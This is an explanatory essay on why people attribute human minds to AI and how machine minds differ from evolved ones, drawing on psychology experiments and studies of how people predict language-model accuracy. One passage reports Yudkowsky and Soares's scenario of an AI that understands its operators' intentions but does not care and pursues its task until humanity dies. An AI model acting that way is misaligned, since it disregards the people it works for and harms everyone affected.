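# Anthropomorphism about machine intelligence, and how machine minds differ from evolved human minds

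## What does it mean to expect a machine to think like a person?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, motives or ways of thinking to something that is not human. People have long done it to animals, storms and rivers, and they now do it to computer programs, as when a driver complains that the navigation system wants to take the motorway or an office worker apologises to a chatbot. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawley, 2019) traces philosophers' worry about the habit to well before computers existed, back to the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who listed among his "Idols of the Tribe" the false belief that human senses are the measure of things.

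Hawley calls anthropomorphism a cognitive bias, and many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also define it as a mistake. A neutral definition that covers both correct and mistaken attributions is more useful. Anthropomorphism then includes attributing pain to a dog, which is very probably right, and attributing spite to a printer, which is wrong. People disagree about which attributions are right for machines that learned to write from human writing, and it would be odd to settle that by definition.

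### Ability, motive and method

People who expect a machine to think like a person expect several things. One is that tasks that are hard for people will be hard for the machine, and tasks that are easy for people will be easy for it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, counts this assumption, "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", among the fallacies of AI research. Machines mastered chess before they mastered walking down a crowded pavement, though chess seems much harder to people. This reversal is often called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts at an adult level and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The pattern does not always hold, since Mitchell's list of the hardest tasks for machines included carrying on a conversation,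 and chatbots have since made that example look dated.

People may also expect a machine to have human wants and feelings. Someone might predict, for example, that AI systems will resent working hard without pay and take revenge on humanity, as a human worker might. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this prediction in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* (2025), an online companion to their book on the risks of AI, although they expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with those risks, argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that underlies vengefulness or a sense of fairness in people. Anyone who predicts resentment therefore needs a separate argument that the machine has something similar.

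People also expect a machine that gets the same result as a person to get it in the same way. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where Mitchell gave the opening talk, uses the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People find it natural to call this "reading", and then come to believe, without looking closely, that the program does much what a human reader does.

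People run together their expectations about a machine's ability, motives and methods because the three go together in humans. A woman who plays chess at grandmaster level almost certainly cares about winning and almost certainly sees familiar patterns on the board, so an observer can infer a good deal about her motives and methods from her ability. With a machine, both inferences can fail. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any accountant, but it has no wish to get the answer right and never learned a times table. The reverse inference can also fail, since a program whose methods are unlike a person's may still do the job well. A machine's ability is therefore only weak evidence of its motives or methods, yet many people arguing about machine minds move from one to another without noticing.

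### Anthropocentrism and mechanomorphism

Anthropocentrism is the use of human intelligence as the measure of all intelligence. A critic can do this without attributing anything human to a machine, for example by denying that a program is intelligent because it lacks some faculty people have. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* that many definitions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cope with a broad range of tasks, amount to "technology with human-like intelligence". Such definitions are circular, and they assume that general intelligence has to be human-like. People also tend to drop a task from what real intelligence requires once machines take it over, until the word covers only what machines cannot yet do.

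Korteling and colleagues propose instead to define intelligence as "the capacity to realize complex goals". This is a good working definition because it applies to a person, an octopus or a chess program, regardless of how closely they resemble one another. It leaves out consciousness, understanding, where the goals come from and whether they are worth having. It also leaves out breadth, which Korteling and colleagues add, along with autonomy and efficiency, only when they define general intelligence. The definition also has two weaknesses. "Complex" needs a scale, and the handiest one is how difficult people find the goal, which makes humans the standard again. And judging how well a system realises its goals requires knowing what they are, which is easy for a chess program but not for a network that learned to continue texts.

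Mechanomorphism is the assumption that an AI must be rigid, literal and uncreative, like a stereotypical machine. Yudkowsky and Soares give as an example the old confidence that computers could never draw pictures people would find beautiful. Another is a scenario that supports their own conclusion, in which an AI continues its task until humanity is dead, never knowing that anyone wanted something different. They argue that an AI that predicts the world well enough to be dangerous will know what its operators meant, but they fear that it will not care. Some stories combine mechanomorphism with anthropomorphism. In *The Matrix*, the machines are cold and logical and therefore feel disgust at human emotion, but disgust is itself a human emotion.

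Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism look like opposite errors but rest on the same assumption, that if a mind works at all, it must work like a human mind. Anthropomorphism is concluding that a machine must be human-like inside because it clearly works. In mechanomorphism, people see that a machine is clearly not human-like and conclude that it cannot really work. Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of mechanomorphism is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who was certain in 1989 that no computer would ever beat him.

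This diagnosis fits the sceptic well, but it is less apt for people who fear a blind, unstoppable machine. They believe the machine works all too well and deny only that it can grasp what people intend. The shared assumption must then be about particular faculties (no understanding except human understanding) rather than whole minds. The assumption may also be partly true. The workshop report warns against hastily treating features of human minds as mere design quirks, because any generally intelligent system might need some of them to some degree. Even if we reject the claim that every working mind is human-like, we still don't know how much a working mind must share with ours. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend looking at how a machine came to be and how it behaves, which requires at least a rough idea of the processes that produce both kinds of mind.

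### Natural selection and training

Natural selection occurs wherever things make copies of themselves, the copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, explains it with an imaginary blob that lives in the ocean and absorbs nutrients. Most copying errors damage a blob, and its line dies out. One day an error makes a blob's membrane twitch in rhythm. The twitching uses energy, but it moves the blob about at random, sometimes into water where fewer competitors have been feeding, so the blob leaves more offspring. Many generations later there are millions of swimmers, though no blob ever intended to swim. Swimming is an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped the blobs' ancestors reproduce. An organism carries out the adaptations it has inherited rather than working out what would leave the most descendants. If the environment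 changes, the old adaptations keep operating until selection slowly alters them one by one.

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Developers first choose an objective, a measure to raise or lower, such as the gap between the network's answer and the correct one. They feed in examples, compute the error, work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it, and adjust all the weights a little accordingly. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Hawley points out that drawing the best line through a scatter of data points is a small version of the same kind of problem, and that many courses begin with it. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network operates, and there is no simple way to read them off the weights.

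A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, is usually trained in more than one stage. In pretraining, it receives passages from a vast stock of mostly human text and assigns a probability to each fragment that might come next. Training then makes the fragment the writer actually used more probable. Since the stock includes chemistry textbooks, love letters and court transcripts, a network that predicts it well must have captured regularities in all of them, including in how people argue and complain. In reinforcement learning, the system takes an action, such as writing an answer or making a move in a game, a person or an automatic check scores the result, and training makes better-scoring actions more likely. The score might come from raters who compare two replies, or from a test of whether a piece of software runs. Because this stage rewards results and needs no human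 example to copy, it can produce ways of working that no person has demonstrated.

Natural selection and neural network training are both forms of optimisation, because each searches among possibilities for those that do better on some measure. The measure is reproduction for selection and whatever the developers chose for training.

### From Turing's test to alignment theory

AI has involved comparison with people since before the field had its name. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw that, because the game takes the human as the standard, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass for a person. Similarly, a person pretending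 to be a machine would be given away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing granted that this objection was very strong, but he replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did in fact play the game well. On that reading, a machine's failure shows very little about whether it can think, although a pass still counts as some evidence that it can.

Sixteen years later, people credited a program with a mind even though it had hardly any abilities. Weizenbaum described the program in *ELIZA* (1966). It scanned a typed sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranking one, split the sentence into parts around it, and combined some of those parts with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it matched "you" and "me", kept the words between them regardless of their meaning, and put "What makes you think I" in front. If it found no keyword, it typed an empty remark or returned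 to something from earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum had the program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum observed that the speaker supplies the knowledge and insight that seem to lie behind the question.

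The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects Joseph Weizenbaum's later accounts of how his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA and knew what it was, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and the tendency to read understanding into a computer's words became known as the ELIZA effect. The story is weak evidence because it concerns one woman and relies on the word of the program's author, and because a person may want privacy from her employer without believing that the machine understands her. Later writers have often confused her with the "young lady" in the famous published dialogue. The Eliza Archaeology project found in the archives that this dialogue exists in several versions and was probably tidied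 up for print.

Researchers have anthropomorphised programs too. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after human faculties and then took the names at face value. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, summarises the fault as naming a thing after what one wants it to do instead of what it does. In a passage that Mitchell quotes at length, McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND begs the question. He suggested that the researcher call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Yudkowsky used the same test in *Truly Part of You*. A program that stores the statement "happiness is a state of mind" appears to know something about happiness, but replacing the suggestive labels with arbitrary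 symbols shows that it doesn't.

Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of the tests researchers use to compare systems. A data set with "reading comprehension" in its title led to headlines about computers reading better than humans, although the test covered only a narrow part of what the title promised. That criticism of the name holds however capable later systems have become. Even knowing how a system works may not do much to stop people from seeing it as a mind. Hawley, a computational astrophysicist by training, had written plenty of programs that approach a solution by repeated correction and had never thought of them as learning anything. Then he watched a small neural network improve at adding binary numbers through a fairly similar process, and felt that he had created a tiny agent. He rebuilt its operations by hand in a spreadsheet, yet two years later, when he showed the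 code to students, he felt much the same excitement again.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) introduced the issue to alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems act as their makers intend. He called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists", attributed it to instincts that evolved for dealing with other humans, and tried to distinguish the features unique to human minds from those of minds in general. His first example was retaliation. A man who is punched in the nose clenches his fists before he has thought about it. An AI without that reflex might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time, or might ask whether the punch was necessary. Yudkowsky (2007) brought the warning into the literature on large-scale dangers with a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which was published in 2008. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized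 it in the orthogonality thesis, which claims that in principle almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Yudkowsky also argued that hitting back when punched is a very unobvious idea for a mind that starts from nothing, and that inventing it independently would take genius. But he expected a real AI to have already gone through archives of the internet, where it would have found thousands or even millions of hints that humans punch back.

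## Why do people read human minds into machines?

The best-known evidence that people see minds in mindless things comes from a film about two and a half minutes long. To make it for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate and photographed them frame by frame, moving them slightly between exposures. The only other object in view was a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. The two triangles collide repeatedly while the disc moves into the rectangle. The large triangle follows the disc inside, and the disc leaves through the door. The two smaller shapes then circle the rectangle, with the large triangle behind them, and leave the screen. The large triangle strikes the sides of the rectangle until they break.

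Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" by the end. The others all saw living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 wrote a connected story. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man. The men fight, the girl hides indoors, she and the second man escape, and the first man wrecks his own room in a rage.

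Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to see the shapes as people and answer questions about them. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, a bully, a villain or something similar. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted protection, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel traced these answers to how the shapes moved. Sudden impacts looked like blows, and shapes that moved together seemed to belong together. The large triangle seemed strong more because it hit more often and drove the small one back than because of its size. When 44 other students watched the film in reverse, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One wrote about Man, Woman and Evil in the grip of Fate, another about a prisoner and his executioner, and a third about parents quarrelling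 over a child.

The result has held up with newer material. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes 32 new colour animations, which 66 people watched and wrote about. They too attributed social meaning without prompting, though the amount varied widely between people and between videos. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) similarly reports that people lean towards seeing a social interaction in moving shapes but disagree about which displays contain one.

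However, people can describe a triangle as angry without believing that it is. One of Heider and Simmel's viewers called the disc "sweet circle" and regretted that she had not caught the exact conversation. She was clearly enjoying herself, and her remarks did not show that she believed a cardboard disc had feelings. Heider and Simmel had also arranged the movements to look like a drama. Their experiment shows how readily people describe movement in terms of motives, but not how many of those descriptions they literally believe.

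### Using one's own mind as a model

Yudkowsky traces the habit to the ancestral environment, where, he and Soares argue in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, the only serious cognitive rivals were other humans. Predicting a rival by working out what each of its brain cells will do is hopeless, but a person already has the same kind of brain as a human rival. They can use it to imagine being in the rival's position, take on something like the rival's state of mind and see what follows. This works as well as it does because humans share most of their mental design.

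The shared design also makes the method hard to notice. Yudkowsky (2006) points out that people take for granted whatever is universal in everyday life. Everyone our ancestors met could feel anger and disgust, so they could predict an outburst without first checking whether the person was capable of those emotions. The method still produces an answer when the other mind is not human, but it fills the gaps with human reactions, which seem to the person predicting like obvious facts about that mind.

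Yudkowsky's example is Agent Smith, a program in *The Matrix*, who shows no emotion while he interrogates the hero. Under enough stress, he loses control and vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows the universal human expression of disgust. Yudkowsky objects that it makes very little sense for an AI to have human emotions and repress them until the pressure becomes too great. The film's writers apparently imagined a person hiding his emotions and mistook this for a mind that has none.

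Yudkowsky and Soares find the same error on the covers of old pulp magazines, where bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. An insect-like alien has no more reason to desire a woman than to desire a pine tree. They guess that the illustrators put themselves in the alien's place, found the woman attractive and noticed nothing odd. The covers never showed men carrying off giant bugs. The illustrators may instead have drawn what sold, without holding any view about aliens. But even then, the pictures made sense to the customers, as they had to in order to sell.

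The same account explains why a mind can seem like a simple explanation when it is an extremely complicated one. The Norse explained lightning by saying that a powerful being was angry. Anyone can follow that at once, because the listener's own brain already has the machinery for anger. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, take far longer to explain, yet Yudkowsky notes that they are enormously simpler than a brain. Similarly, "the program is being stubborn" seems like a simple explanation of a software fault only because listeners already understand stubbornness from their own minds.

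In *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, a review of the psychological literature, Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that people sort what they meet into evolved categories, such as tools, plants and predators, and that each category brings automatic expectations. The most important division is between agents, whose behaviour people explain by beliefs and feelings, and everything else. Robots and AI systems fit neither group, because they are artefacts that act. People therefore treat them inconsistently, as animals, tools, toys or children. Many feel compassion when they watch someone kick a robot dog, but few think it callous to bang a computer keyboard in anger.

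Nobody can run an experiment on the ancestral environment, so this part of the story rests on plausibility. Other animals also complicate Yudkowsky's version, since people who hunted deer and avoided lions had to predict minds unlike their own. They may have stretched the methods they used on one another, or had other methods as well. The account is better at explaining why people mistakenly see human minds in machines than when they do. It doesn't explain, for example, why someone pleads with a printer one day and treats it as an ordinary appliance the next.

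### Knowledge, control and company

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory that explains that variation with three factors. One is the knowledge that comes to mind. People usually know much more about being human than about how an animal or a machine works, so they start with what they know about people. They may then correct their first impression if they have better knowledge and make the effort to use it.

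Another factor is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Harris (2020) explains that this motivation makes anthropomorphism more likely when something does not work as intended. A person who blames the failure on the thing's mind regains a sense of control and a way to predict what it will do next, though the predictions may be poor. For example, a driver who decides that his car is moody can expect more trouble on cold mornings, but replacing the battery would help him more.

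The remaining factor is the wish for company. People who lack human contact have more reason to find a companion in a pet or a device. The theory therefore has a practical use that the evolutionary story lacks, since it implies that how much a chatbot seems like a person will vary between users, and over time for the same user.

The factors can have opposite effects. The engineer who most wants to control a machine is often also the person who knows most about how it works, so her desire for control makes her more likely to explain it in human terms while her knowledge makes her less likely to. The theory does not predict which effect will be stronger. An experiment that changes one factor and holds the others constant is therefore more informative than a survey, but it needs a way to measure how much mind people attribute to a machine.

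### What kind of mind people perceive

The usual measure of how people attribute minds comes from a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They asked people to compare characters, including a baby, a robot and God, on a range of mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions. One was experience, the capacity to feel, which includes hunger, pain, joy and anger. The other was agency, the capacity to plan and act, which includes memory, self-control and telling right from wrong. People credited the baby with much experience and little agency, and the robot with some agency and hardly any experience.

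The psychologist Bertram Malle thinks two dimensions are too few. In *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, the slides of a talk, he lists capacities that the 2007 survey left out, including choosing freely, perceiving, believing and having values. Four studies using more than 70 capacities yielded three main dimensions, which Malle calls affect, moral-social cognition and reality interaction. The number depends partly on which questions researchers ask. It matters more that people don't treat mind as a single quantity, so someone may be sure that a machine remembers and plans but also sure that it feels nothing.

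Malle also tested how a robot's appearance affects the mind people see in it. He and his colleagues had volunteers score 251 robots for features such as eyes, arms and skin, picked 24 that differed widely in appearance, and asked 510 people to rate the mind of one robot each. People attributed more of all three kinds of capacity to robots that looked more human, with correlations of 0.60 for affect, 0.52 for moral-social cognition and 0.49 for reality interaction. These correlations are sizeable, but they come from averages for only 24 robots, and choosing robots from the extremes tends to inflate a correlation.

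### Machines, tools and companions

A language model has no face or arms, and most people know it through a text box and what they have heard about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether what people hear affects which mental capacities they attribute to language models (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). In November 2024 they recruited 470 adults in the United States without specialist knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the fourth watched no video.

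Chen and colleagues based the videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The machine video described the causes that produce a language model's text, and the tool video described what the models are good for. The companion video used the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short explanation of how the models learn from data. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

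People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. The averages were 5.00 and 4.47 for cognitive capacities, and 2.15 and 1.62 for emotional ones. Ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness did not differ. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were not only repeating what they had heard. In August 2025, a follow-up with 604 new participants and a shorter list of capacities produced the same pattern.

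Chen and colleagues' experiment comes close to varying the first factor in the three-factor theory, the knowledge people have available when they think about a machine, although they did not design it to test the theory. The test is imperfect because a video about companionship may also make viewers want company, and participants may have guessed what answers the researchers expected. The shift of half a point was also modest. Even after the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers had not come to believe that language models feel.

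People who had watched the machine or tool video rated language models' mental capacities no lower than people who had watched nothing, perhaps because they already thought of the models mainly as machines or tools. However, people who had watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than people who had watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), contrary to the common assumption that people trust a machine more when they see more mind in it. In the follow-up, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model, some of whose answers contradicted themselves. The machine video made people less likely to rely on those answers.

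### Politeness towards computers

How people behave towards a machine may differ from what they say about it when asked. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University had people take a lesson from a computer and then judge how well it had taught them. People who answered on the same computer were more positive than those who answered on another computer or on paper, much as people tend to judge someone more kindly to their face. In related experiments, people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices.

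The participants were used to computers and did not think that a computer deserved politeness, so Nass and Youngme Moon called their behaviour mindless. They argued that a few social cues, such as words on a screen or a role that a person usually fills, trigger well-practised habits whether or not the user believes the computer has feelings. This research programme became known as "computers are social actors".

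The politeness effect may not have lasted. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original study with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that people no longer treated the computers as if they were human. She suggested that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new. We cannot tell from one failed replication whether people changed or the original effect was fragile, but in either case it would be rash to treat the politeness findings as a fixed law of human behaviour.

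Chatbots provide many more social cues than those desktop computers did. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 ChatGPT responses from a public collection of conversations and responses to 100 prompts of their own, and sorted the human-like expressions into 17 kinds. These include apologies ("I apologize for the confusion"), references to thinking ("I think the prompt...") and displays of pleasure ("Glad you enjoyed it!"). Even a disclaimer that begins "As an AI language model, I" uses the first person. The collection shows what kinds of cue occur but not how common they are, because Karami and colleagues chose half of the 2,000 responses for containing words such as "I" and "you". They also used older models and did not measure how the cues affected users.

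### Automatic bias, heuristic or inference?

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what kind of process produces anthropomorphism. Laakasuo and colleagues treat it as a largely automatic tendency that misleads people when they deal with AI. Dacey, in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, treats it as a heuristic, a quick rule of thumb that people apply unconsciously. It works well enough with humans but often fails with other animals, and only testing can show when.

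Dacey's main example is a photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee, taken shortly before his space flight in 1961. Ham seems to be grinning with excitement or pride, but in chimpanzees this expression is a "fear grin", and he was probably terrified. Misreading his expression does not overestimate his intelligence, since fear takes no less intelligence than happiness. Dacey uses this to criticise Morgan's Canon, a common rule in animal psychology that, in its modern form, tells researchers to prefer the simplest mental process that can predict the behaviour. The rule guards against overestimating intelligence, so it would not have prevented this mistake.

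Knowing that Ham was frightened does not make him look frightened, either. Dacey cites research in which religious people told stories about God that gave him human limitations, contradicting their own theology. He doubts that warnings or expertise offer much protection, and draws on experiments about racial bias. In one, telling people to avoid using race made their errors more biased. Planning to think the word "safe" on seeing a black face reduced the bias, but planning to think "accurate" did not. None of these experiments was about animals or machines, so Dacey is arguing by analogy, but the analogy gives some reason to doubt that telling people not to anthropomorphise will achieve much.

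AI researchers may be no less prone to anthropomorphism. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that their field is too quick to see human-like understanding in patterns inside a network. Other researchers had been able to read the rough location of places from a language model's internal activity, and some people took this as a sign that the model had learned more than word patterns. Altmeyer and colleagues fed noisy coordinates, mixed with random numbers, into a small untrained network and could still recover a rough map. This only partly undercuts the earlier finding, because they supplied the coordinates themselves, while the language model had to learn geography from text. But they are right that a map inside a network is not enough to show that the network understands geography as a person does.

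Malle argues that anthropomorphism is a selective inference from particular cues, not an automatic response. He traces these inferences back to infancy, when children already take eyes and responsive movement as signs of an agent. His research on blame supports the idea that people do not simply treat a machine as another person. In one dilemma, a train carrying four miners is about to crash, and either a repairman or a robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. People thought that much the same norms applied to both. But when the decision was not to divert the train, they blamed the robot more than the repairman, by about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate difference.

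Malle hypothesizes that people imagine themselves making the man's decision, feel how hard it would be to sacrifice someone, and so find his inaction easier to excuse, but that they do not do this for the robot. When the story said that the robot "struggles with the difficult decision", the gap shrank to 0.25. If Malle is right, Yudkowsky's account needs a qualification. People may well predict other humans by putting themselves in their place, but they need some prompt, perhaps only a single sentence, to do the same with a machine that makes decisions.

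Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether a quick impression is automatic from whether it depends on cues. It can be both, just as a smoke alarm goes off automatically but responds to little other than smoke. Heider and Simmel's results fit this description, since specific movements produced specific impressions in almost every viewer. Varrier and Finn (2026) likewise find that simple visual features influence whether people see an interaction as social, and that each person's response to those features is distinctive and stable. Considered beliefs are more flexible, as the low ratings for emotion in Chen and colleagues' experiment show, and people can hold them while still seeing a happy chimpanzee or a furious triangle.

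The impression is correct only if the cue and the trait occur together in the thing being judged. A grin is good evidence of happiness in a human but bad evidence of it in a chimpanzee. Fluent first-person writing was excellent evidence of a human mind when only humans could produce it. A language model produces such writing because it learned from text that people wrote, so readers cannot judge from fluency alone how much else the model has in common with people.

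## How wrong are people's expectations of AI?

Researchers can measure how wrong people are about an AI system's abilities by asking them to predict which questions it will answer correctly, then comparing the predictions with the results. Expectations about its feelings and motives are harder to check because there is no agreed test of what a machine feels or wants. Surveys can record these expectations, but how wrong they are is still disputed.

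People can credit a machine with more of some trait than it has (over-attribution) or with less (under-attribution). One person can make both errors about the same program, for instance by trusting its arithmetic too much and its translations too little. Her overall opinion of the program might then be about right, even though she uses it for the wrong jobs.

### Predicting ChatGPT's maths answers

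*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tests whether people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans, including those that almost everyone solved.

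In December 2023, 911 people recruited online each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems, which was too high, and about 65% on the hardest, which was too low. Their average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right, so a survey about ChatGPT's overall maths ability would have missed both errors.

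People seem to have predicted ChatGPT's performance much as they would predict that of a person who is very good at maths. Estimates for the random person fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT, from around 85% to 30%. But this gap may not mean that people partly set aside the human order of difficulty when they think about a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random person, and found that their estimates for that person fell about as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT.

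To explain the pattern, Dreyfuss and Raux borrow from item response theory, the statistical method that testing bodies use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from patterns of right and wrong answers. In their model, a person judging an AI assumes that it has a single level of ability in a subject. Its chance of success rises with that ability and falls with the difficulty of the problem. The person doesn't know how difficult the problem is for the AI, and so fills the gap with how difficult it is for people:

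perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people project human difficulty onto the AI. At 0 they correctly judge how hard a task is for the AI, and at 1 they assume it is as hard for the AI as it is for humans.

The model also predicts how people will react to a single result. For a pupil, failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, because even weak pupils usually solve those, and solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability. Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers and let them revise their estimate of how it would do on a different, hard problem. Seeing it solve one of the hardest problems raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points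 more than seeing it fail a hard one. In an interview in Zaino's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux says people overreact to "both hard successes and easy mistakes".

The participants' guess was sensible for people who had never seen the results, because hard school problems often need more steps, and every extra step gives any solver another chance to make a mistake. But the guess was wrong for this model on this test. Dreyfuss and Raux say that their figures come from an older model and do not describe AI in general. If a newer model solved all the problems, the same expectations would be too low, especially for the hardest problems.

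Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes misreads a question and answers a different one. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food would both be useless to her, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers found pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one much less reasonable than the other. They showed the more reasonable answers to 451 current or expecting parents and the less reasonable ones to 454.

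Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among parents who saw the unreasonable mistakes. At the end, 39% of these parents chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and parents rated most of its answers highly useful, so those who turned away because of a strange mistake were probably underestimating its ability. In some systems, though, a strange mistake may well be a worse sign than an ordinary one.

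### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test sets for language models, and covered subjects such as law, literature and logical puzzles.

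For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. They inferred nothing about arithmetic from a correct answer about a television comedy. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those in later rounds. BERT predicted these changes fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple rule based only on whether the earlier answer was correct scored 0.60. People's generalisations are therefore regular enough to predict from the wording of the questions. Wrong answers also seem to influence people more, since BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

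These generalisations matter because people rely on them when deciding what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The more capable one can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose a user has ten questions in each of the three subjects. She sees that the simpler model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only those questions and gets ten right answers. She assumes that the more capable model can do all of mathematics, gives it all thirty questions, and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. The more capable model is more useful to her if wrong answers do no harm, but the two are equally useful if each wrong answer cancels out a right one. If wrong answers do more harm than that, she is better off with the simpler model, even though it can do less.

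Vafa and colleagues then scored eight real models on how well people's expectations matched their performance. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. The researchers then put more weight on wrong answers, to represent a cautious user who relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure it will answer correctly. With this weighting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because people who see a few good answers become too optimistic about the rest.

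The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's predictions of what people would believe, not on the beliefs of people who had seen those models' answers. The score also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so with nearly all the weight on wrong answers, it measures roughly how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's low score therefore means that its mistakes were slightly harder to foresee than Alpaca's, but a user could still encounter fewer of them. All eight models are now old, so the result mainly illustrates how better performance can make the remaining errors more harmful.

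In one case, participants who saw a model correctly answer a question about David Hume's view of the basis of morality became more confident that it could tell which of two short stories described a clear moral wrong. One story involved a stabbing, and the other a parent who took away a child's games. Llama-2, a model released by Meta in 2023, answered the Hume question correctly but got the one about the stories wrong.

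### A worked example: the integral and the boxes

A stockroom manager watches an AI model solve a difficult integral. She has thousands of photographs of shelves and wants to know how many boxes each one shows. Counting is far easier than calculus for people, so she gives the model the photographs and does not check its counts.

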